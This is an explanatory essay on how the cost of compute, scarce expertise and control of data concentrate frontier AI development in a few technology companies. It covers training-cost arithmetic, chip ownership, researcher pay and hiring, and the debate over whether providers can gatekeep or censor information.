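# Concentration of machine-learning expertise and data in a few technology companies: dependence, gatekeeping and censorship

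## The argument in outline, from costly training to control over information

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come from a small number of companies. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, staff with rare skills and very large collections of data, and critics argue that hardly anyone else can combine all three. They conclude that people, businesses and governments that rely on such models come to depend on the providers (the companies that run the models and offer them as a service), lose some control over their own data, and leave a few firms to decide who may use AI and what it will say. How much power those firms have depends on which steps in making and running a model they control.

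### From raw data to an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Developers and hired data workers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They then delete duplicates, filter out some harmful content and convert the rest into a form usable for training.

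General training, or pre-training, follows. A model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. In a typical exercise for a language model, a training program hides a word, has the network guess it, and adjusts the weights so that the right word becomes a little more likely next time. The hidden word is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand and developers can use as much text as they can get. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, gave this as one reason why models could grow so large. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold a wide range of information and patterns. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers use the word "compute" for both this processing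 work and the chips that do it.

A pre-trained model is good at continuing a text but poor at following instructions, so developers make it usable through post-training. They train it further on selected examples, then reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. For mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers directly. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour, although machine-generated examples are replacing some of that labour. Post-training also influences which requests the model refuses.

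Developers can save money through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it quickly spreads capabilities to developers with modest budgets, sometimes even when the stronger model's owner keeps the weights secret.

Before release, developers usually build the model into a larger product with a chat window, web search and often a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. The product may therefore withhold information either because the filter blocks it or because post-training taught the model not to provide it. The provider can change the filter at any time without changing the model, but behavior learned in post-training is stored in the model's weights and is copied along with them.

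Answering requests also takes compute. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests there, whether users type them into a chat window or their software sends them through an API, the interface through which programs reach the model. The provider can therefore read, keep or block any request, or replace the model that answers it. With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. However, they must find the compute themselves, and they still rely on someone else having paid for the training.

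### Landlords and tenants

"A few companies" can mean either of two groups. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle) own the largest data centres and the chips inside them. The laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the models. Google and Meta belong to both groups, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent data-centre capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon among OpenAI's suppliers, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft among Anthropic's.

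Google sells computing power to a laboratory whose models compete with its own. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reported that Google had also agreed to cover lease payments on data centres it does not own, as a way of selling the AI chips it designs. Nvidia is neither a hyperscaler nor a laboratory, but both need the leading AI chips it designs and the software that goes with them.

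A hyperscaler can affect whether a laboratory has enough machines to train and serve a model, but the laboratory decides what the model will and won't do. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that several competing models may all run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so that a wide choice of products hides dependence on a few suppliers. This is a good reason to worry about supply but a weaker one to worry about content, since assistants running in the same data centre can still give different answers.

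### Five claims

The whole argument, from costly training to control over information, consists of five claims. Each can be false while the others are true.

1. Training a frontier model needs scarce inputs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) puts the cost down mainly to computing power, data and talent. The claim fails if cheaper methods let ordinary organisations reach the frontier.
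2. Few firms hold those inputs. Something can be expensive and still be open to anyone who raises the money. The claim fails if newcomers, universities or governments can rent the chips, hire the staff and license the data on ordinary terms.
3. Users come to depend on those firms. Marciniak describes how a customer adapts its data, its security procedures and the skills of its staff to one supplier, and then finds that moving would cost too much. Economists call this lock-in. The claim fails if switching stays cheap, or if open-weight models are good enough for most purposes.
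4. Dependence gives the firms power over access and data. They can set terms, keep records and withdraw a model, sometimes under orders, as when a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two Claude models for all customers in June 2026 (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its account). The claim fails to the extent that contracts, courts or regulators bind the firms.
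5. The firms could use that power to suppress information. This is a claim about what could happen, so the absence of a known case does not refute it. But a bare possibility is not worth much. The claim has force only if the firms have the technical means and some motive, and if users have nowhere else to go.

An argument of this kind is weaker than it feels, because all five claims must hold. If a reader thinks each claim 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it hold, they should put the whole chain at about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). This illustration slightly understates the critics' case, because the later claims do not always depend on the earlier ones. A hospital can lock itself into a mediocre model that dozens of firms could have built, and a government can order providers to suppress a topic even in a market with many providers. Refuting the claim about scarce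 inputs therefore removes only one route to censorship.

### Where the worry came from

Some of the first people to put this worry in writing worked in the AI laboratories. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to avoid enabling uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". The charter concerned artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources" and to publish less of its research in future for reasons of safety and security. The pledge covers how people use the technology and how OpenAI uses its influence, but it does not limit how large OpenAI may become. A laboratory that gathers resources and publishes less is a fair example of what concerns the critics.

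Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive returned to the theme in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman described a choice between power held by "a small handful of companies" and power spread among people, and firmly supported the second. Altman also conceded that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of compute and had become a much larger force in the world. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Altman had omitted another option, many competing providers. Wide access to one company's model lets more people use AI but does not give them control over it. Altman wrote that key decisions should not be left to laboratories alone and should involve democratic processes, but named no particular process.

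Academic work on the subject began with the position of universities themselves. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) opens with a remark by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that a few companies held the power, the expertise and the data. Ahmed and Wahed tested part of this claim on 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They took 2012 as the turning point because a network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest that year and surprised the field. They used conferences outside AI, which the surprise had barely affected, to estimate how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without it. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than estimated, while universities in the middle of the world rankings published 14 fewer.

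Ahmed and Wahed attributed the shift in publishing to a "compute divide" between those who could afford the new hardware and those who could not. Their evidence for the shift is better than their evidence for its cause, which they inferred partly from the words in the papers. Conference papers show who does research, so they bear on the claims that the inputs are scarce and that few hold them, but hardly at all on whether a customer can leave a provider.

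Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, extended the argument from research to society. They coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They wrote that such models have a "fundamental centralizing nature" and that the cost of entry would keep rising until even well-funded start-ups, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, found it hard to compete with the largest technology companies. The forecast was too pessimistic about OpenAI and Anthropic, which both now build frontier models. It was more accurate about resources, since both rent data centres from the largest technology companies.

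Bommasani and colleagues also argued that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products that others build on it. The same would presumably be true of a model's tendency to avoid a topic, unless the people adapting the model train it out. They also feared that governments using these models in public services would hand decisions over to corporate suppliers. They compared the economics to those of defence and semiconductor manufacturing, where huge capital costs leave room for only a few firms. The comparison is reasonable for the first two claims but doesn't help with the last, because making chips does not let a company choose what people read on their screens.

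*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) objected that companies scrape the open internet and hire crowdworkers to produce more data, while the public, whose writing and pictures make up much of the material, has no say at any point. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* argued that because one model can serve so many kinds of work, a firm that came to dominate might, in the extreme case, be competing for the entire economy rather than one market.

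### Four terms, one of them in dispute

Data sovereignty is the ability of a person, an organisation or a state to decide where its data are kept, who may use them and whose law governs them. It does not require a country to build everything itself. Marciniak judges sovereignty by whether a public institution can in practice protect its data, inspect the systems it uses, keep services running during a disruption and change supplier. A ministry may have full legal authority over a system but no staff who can check how it works.

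Gatekeeping is a provider's power to decide who may use which models, and for what. Providers exercise much of this power through their terms of service, which can restrict certain kinds of research or content and allow them to suspend accounts.

A refusal is a model's failure to give requested content because of a rule or its training. The term does not imply that the refusal was right or wrong. Anthropic, for instance, put safeguards on one of its models to prevent misuse in cybersecurity and some other fields, and acknowledged that many users found them too broad. A person defending a network may ask the same question as a person attacking it, so a refusal that stops the attacker will also frustrate the defender.

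Censorship is the deliberate suppression of ideas or information by an authority, and people disagree about whether a private provider's rules can amount to it. On the narrow view, only a state can censor, because only a state can forbid everyone to speak. A company that declines to produce a text is then like a newspaper that declines an article, because the author can go elsewhere. European law leans this way in at least one respect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, but it binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, and does not give people a direct claim against every business decision.

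The wider view depends on whether people really "can take it elsewhere". Marciniak does not use the term censorship but argues that private rules may come to resemble the rules of a public space. On this account, the risk to rights is greatest when a service matters for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can obtain an effective review of them. These four conditions seem a better guide than the label "censorship", since an investigator can check them all. However, they leave out intention, which is part of the definition of censorship. If a model says little about a subject because its training data contained little, that is not deliberate suppression, even if the user cannot tell the difference.

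Government orders are easier to classify. When a state makes a provider block a political topic, it is censorship under both views, whoever owns the servers.

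## Why few organisations can pay for frontier training

The first of the five claims, that frontier models need scarce inputs, is largely about money. Skilled staff and data are scarce too, but compute is usually the largest expense, and a short formula gives a fair estimate of its cost.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, the chips use each weight in one multiplication and one addition to guess what comes next. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much work again. That makes roughly six operations per weight per token:

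training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" here means the number of weights used to process each token. In many recent models, that is only some of the network's weights.

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 25 million hours, or nearly 3,000 years, so a developer might instead use 25,000 chips for six weeks, which is the same number of chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $50 million.

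The speed and price in this example are assumptions, and changing them can change the estimate a great deal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same method to estimate costs for the models of two Chinese companies. They assumed that a run achieves between 15 and 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed, and that an hour on the chip costs between $1.50 and $3. On those assumptions, the model in our example would cost between $43 million and about $200 million. Published training costs are similarly uncertain even when the model's size is public, and the size of most frontier models is not.

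Developers tend to enlarge a model and its training data together, because a bigger network needs more text to make use of its size. Raising both tenfold multiplies the operations by 100, so a $50 million training run would become a $5 billion one. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain that companies are willing to spend this much because "scaling laws", regularities that let a developer predict how much a model will improve with more compute, make the investment less risky. Developers may still not know whether customers will pay for the improvement.

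### What frontier runs have cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. A developer still has its chips after a run ends, so charging their full price to one model would exaggerate the cost. The paper instead counts the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. It estimates that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value in the first year, mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar. A $30,000 chip, for example, would cost a run about $1.10 an hour, before servers, networking and power.

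By this method, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, the team repeated the calculation using cloud rental prices for chips. These costs were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the cost of any one model. For instance, Cottier and colleagues put Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, while Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute behind the same model.

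For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, the team also estimated the total development cost. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent, research staff 29 to 49 per cent including their company shares, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figures are the roughest, since the team had to guess from the contributor lists on research papers how much of their time each person had given.

GPT-4 was the most expensive training run in the data, at $40 million. If the trend continued, a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027, and the team wrote that only the best-funded organisations could then finance a frontier model.

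Less is known about the runs of 2026, because the developers of closed models disclose little about them. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the growth of AI and employs several of the 2024 study's researchers, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 14 times as many as for the imaginary model above, and at the same speed and price the run would cost about $700 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the institute's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, compared with the roughly 18 times expected from the 2024 trend. An undisclosed run may well have matched the trend, but there is also evidence that developers began enlarging their models more slowly. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each of OpenAI's main GPT models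 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before it until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025, after the very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed.

Total spending did not slow when growth in the size of training runs did. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, also reported that OpenAI raised its long-term compute target by more than $250 billion in five months.

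### The bill beyond the final run

A company can need tens of billions of dollars a year even though the largest known training run cost some hundreds of millions. Some of that money pays for the compute to run models for customers, but research can take more. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) examined the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went on research and development and, by Downing's estimate, less than a third went on serving customers.

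AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and about a tenth of that, some $500 million, on final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, machine-generated training data, basic research and models that were never released. They found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

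The cost of the final training run, the figure usually quoted, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of entry. Even specialists may have underestimated the total. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. OpenAI's spending in 2024 was ten times what it spent on final runs, although that figure covers all its research that year, not only the work behind particular models.

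Hardware is the other hidden cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips and servers for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amount they attributed to the training run. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data centre cost $38 billion to build and equip by 2026. A newcomer can rent instead, but probably on worse terms than established laboratories get. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic paid significantly more for compute under short-term commitments than under its multi-year contracts, and that the company blamed the difference for most of its operating loss that quarter. Anthropic has the revenue to sign multi-year contracts and is moving to them. A start-up that no provider would trust with a five-year contract has to keep paying the higher price.

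If nine-tenths of the leader's research spending goes on finding out what works, a follower that already knows the answer can save much of that money. Denain and Wu list several ways to learn it: researchers publish some ideas and gossip about others, outsiders can study how a model behaves, competitors can use distillation, and sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible.

If followers skip the exploration, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute than of the leader's. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, fits this prediction. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would be too without its video models, whose training cost is particularly uncertain. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, both Chinese companies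 built competitive models on research budgets of less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, so a follower needs far less money than a leader, whatever the reason.

Newcomers can still reach the frontier if they have the money. Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in March 2023. Within 17 months, its Grok-2 was among the top three models on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market, but few people could have raised the money as easily as Musk.

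### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The institute compares chips of different makes by converting their rated speed into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Rated speed is an imperfect measure of actual performance, and the count misses some chips, but such errors are unlikely to change the finding that these companies own most of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone holds about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

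Many of the companies that use these chips rent them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The ranges are wide, especially for the laboratories inside Google and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier models, advertising and other business.

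| Developer | Compute in use, in H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Meta, with some rented capacity |
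| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million | Mostly its own data centres |

The five labs' compute adds up to the equivalent of about 6 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were installed and running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and work such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show on social media.

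This partly supports the critics' argument. The laboratories have not bought up the world's chips, and a newcomer with enough money could in principle outbid companies that use them for advertising. The companies that rent out chips are in a stronger position, because most ways of getting a large supply go through four or five companies. Even the one independent builder in the table agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of one data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

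The spare capacity may not last. In a simple case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. They would hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Newer figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show a similar pattern. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than either laboratory's spending on compute.

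### Why the largest developers have an advantage

Whether a market ends up with few firms depends on how the cost per customer changes as a firm grows. High costs alone are not enough: hotels are expensive to build, yet there are many of them. Korinek and Vipra base their case on this cost per customer, and divide the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training is a very large fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the model. Adapting the model to a particular kind of work is a smaller fixed cost. Answering each request costs little.

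Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $20 a year to run for each user. With 10 million users, the developer must collect $120 from each to break even in the first year, but with 500 million it needs only $22. Because of this economy of scale, a smaller rival with an equally good model would have to charge more than five times as much or lose money.

Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model serves many kinds of work and they can spread the cost of pre-training it over many lines of business. A firm that wants to sell only legal advice can either train its own model for that one market or rent a general model that customers in other markets have already helped to pay for. Renting will usually be cheaper, and it makes the firm a customer of the developer.

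Some of the forces that concentrated social networks are weaker in the market for AI models. One person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. Users' conversations supply some training data, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard them as the main source of improvement. Where each extra batch of data helps less than the last, a company that is behind can catch up.

Korinek and Vipra worry more about the rising cost of staying at the frontier. If the whole industry earned $100 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each firm had to spend $20 billion a year to keep its model at the frontier, the market could support five firms. If that spending doubled and the market did not grow, it could support only two. In the extreme case there would be room for only one, which economists call a natural monopoly. But the market has been growing too, and in 2024 they could not tell whether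 costs or revenue would rise faster.

Revenue has so far kept up with compute spending. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculate that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, about as fast as its compute spending. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, as Nolan reports, while its compute spending grew about fourfold.

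With figures like these, a leading company can pay for the next model out of the income from the last. Better models bring in customers, whose money buys the compute to train a better model. Investors also put in money because they expect this cycle to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. OpenAI has relied more heavily on its investors, since it spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

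The cycle may also have a shortcut that bypasses customers. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory uses its best model to speed up work on the next one and so pulls further ahead. In 2024 this was mostly a prediction. Mowshowitz now reads it as Anthropic's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic believes it would lose to its rivals without the loop. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Heavy use need not mean an equal gain in speed. If the gain is real, the companies that keep their strongest models to themselves for longest will benefit most.

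### What would break the loop

Competition could leave developers without enough money to train frontier models. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, the leading models were so alike that users comparing two answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55 per cent of the time. Rivals with such similar products are under pressure to cut prices until they barely cover the cost of answering a request, which leaves nothing for training. By Nolan's figures, falling prices have not yet done Anthropic much harm. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and it earned $17 billion in the third quarter.

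The greater danger for a leading laboratory is that it has promised to spend money it has not yet earned. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, most of it to compute and infrastructure. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that the company will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover its compute commitments. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Even the slower rate, if it lasted, would more than quadruple revenue in a year, so the loop was intact in the autumn, but there was less room for revenue to fall short.

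OpenAI is under more visible strain. In The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), people familiar with its finances expect it to use up another $40 billion in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion while its revenue stagnates. The Information also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents for chips. Lower rents help newcomers, but they are a problem for a company that has signed for years of capacity at the old price.

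The hyperscalers, the large cloud companies that rent out computing power, also face financial limits. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their AI investment for the year at nearly $700 billion. According to Epoch AI, their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their ordinary business in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow more. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic nevertheless found that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of compute.

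Scale may be the firmer limit. Once the leading laboratories have taken up the world's spare capacity, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling their compute each year after that, the world would have to more than double its investment in AI annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

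These failures would not all have the same effect on concentration. If the money ran short while bigger models kept getting better, some laboratories would drop out or sell themselves to richer companies. Korinek and Vipra think something like this had already begun in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired staff or licensed technology from three struggling start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai. They also note that many digital platforms competed fiercely and lost heavily for years before one or two took the market. If bigger training runs stopped producing better models, the cost of reaching the frontier would instead level off, and followers with a fraction of the money would have time to catch up.

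## How expertise gathers in companies

A company trying to catch up may have enough money for chips, but it still has to find people who can use them well. Staff are among the largest costs of developing a frontier model, and much of what they know has never been published.

### What the experts know

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers spread the training over thousands. Some groups of chips hold identical copies of the network, process different pieces of text and average the resulting changes to the weights. Within a group, each chip may hold only one part of the network and pass its results to other chips. The chips must repeatedly wait for one another, and one broken chip can delay all the others.

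If each chip in a cluster of 25,000 fails on average once in five years, the cluster has a failure every 105 minutes. The software saves the weights at intervals so that training can resume from the last copy. If each failure still wastes 15 minutes, the cluster loses a seventh of its time, or about $7 million of a $50 million run. A team that recovers in five minutes loses about $2.4 million. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, note that engineers often have to fix such failures by hand. They describe running a large cluster as a separate discipline that is uncommon in universities, where doctoral students mostly work alone or in small teams.

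Choosing the training data takes a different skill. Developers decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary web text to include, and how often to repeat the best material. They can test mixtures on small models, but the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a full-size one. Good choices can save a lot of compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, which the survey credits to careful pruning and selection of the data.

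Expertise also includes knowing what failed. If ten plausible ways to improve a model cost $1 million each to test and only two work, a newcomer spends $10 million to find the two, while someone who has seen the results can go straight to them. Trials and other exploratory work took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

### What companies publish

Research papers contain little of this. They mostly report what worked. Besiroglu and colleagues add that large-scale training often relies on software that each laboratory builds for itself. Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish what they know.

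Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025. Developers released 80 of them without the code used to train them, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how openly they describe their models, fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

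Companies alone built 87 of the 95 models. Universities alone built one, companies and universities together built five, and other organisations built two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 between them.

These shares depend on Epoch AI's choice of models. It picks them by hand, looking for advances in performance, historical importance or frequent citation, and Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census. A large budget makes an advance in performance more likely, so the method favours companies. Industry's share of all models trained in 2025 would probably be much lower than its 92 per cent share of Epoch AI's list, because university groups train many small models. Still, the finding that most important models come from companies would be wrong only if Epoch AI had overlooked dozens of important university models.

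Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68 per cent of the 2024 total against industry's 11 per cent. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024, while industry's share of notable models grew. The 2024 count may change as citations accumulate, but the fall is what one would expect if companies were not publishing their best work.

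### Pay, chips and a small circle of people

A company that wants unpublished knowledge has to hire someone who has it. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) measured what companies pay by linking the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to government employment records. In 2001 the top 1 per cent of earners in industry made $595,000 a year and their counterparts in universities $301,000. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, after adjusting for inflation.

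The highest pay has since risen far above those figures. According to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay*, Meta recruited the researcher Andrew Tulloch with a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, and Tulloch has already decided to leave. Few start-ups can match such pay. Fortune (2026) reported that newer laboratories can offer founding staff shares that may one day be worth billions, but not the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI pay to many employees.

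Computing power also attracts researchers. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), leading researchers say they care about access to compute and influence over what gets built, as well as money. Some also believe their skills will lose value once AI can do more of the research, which is a reason to take a large offer now.

Companies find it hard to keep the people they hire. Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher at Google, left for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google for Anthropic. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, lost four co-founders within a year. Such moves spread knowledge among the leading laboratories and make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but they do much less for anyone else. Companies also fight over what their former employees take with them. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former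 Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

In a working paper, Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large companies sometimes hire researchers at high pay mainly to keep them from rivals. In a commentary, the International Center for Law & Economics is wary of this argument and cites the economist Ronald Coase's complaint that economists reach for monopoly as an explanation whenever a business practice puzzles them. Hoarding researchers also looks like a poor long-term strategy because they often leave, and an idle researcher can join a competitor that offers real work and plenty of chips.

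### Hiring the team and leaving the company

A large company can also hire most of a start-up's experts at once, including its founders and leading researchers, and pay the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The fee compensates the start-up's investors. Because the large company doesn't buy the start-up, the deal may escape the review that competition authorities give to ordinary mergers.

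Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024. Reuters reported that Microsoft would pay about $650 million, use Inflection's models and hire most of its staff. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.ai's technology and rehired Shazeer, one of that company's founders. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion. In July 2025, according to Reuters, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers but took no stake in the company.

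Each deal moved experts from a small company to a hyperscaler, and left the small company to carry on without them. The effect on competition is mixed, because the prospect of such a payment may encourage other researchers to found start-ups. The buyer also doesn't necessarily get a lasting advantage, as Google kept Shazeer for only about two years.

### Are universities losing their experts?

Universities once built most of the large models. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable machine-learning models and found that, among those that used the most compute for their time, the share built by academic laboratories fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. In papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with an author from industry reported using hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. Lack of money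 explains much of this gap but perhaps not all of it, because academics also study many questions that do not need large models.

Researchers moved into companies too. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that 21 per cent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. In MIT Sloan's account of the paper, Thompson concludes that academics are getting priced out of the field. Established professors also left, though in small numbers. Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a count by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin of 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 62 of them to found start-ups. The departures were concentrated in top-ranked departments, which train the most influential students.

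The newest figures do not fit a simple drain. Stanford HAI uses an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada to track where new AI doctorates find work:

| First job of new AI doctorates | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
| Universities | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |

Companies hired slightly more graduates in 2024 than in 2022, but their share fell because universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates in these jobs. The percentages exclude people who were unemployed, self-employed or in other kinds of work. Including them lowers companies' share in 2024 to 63 per cent.

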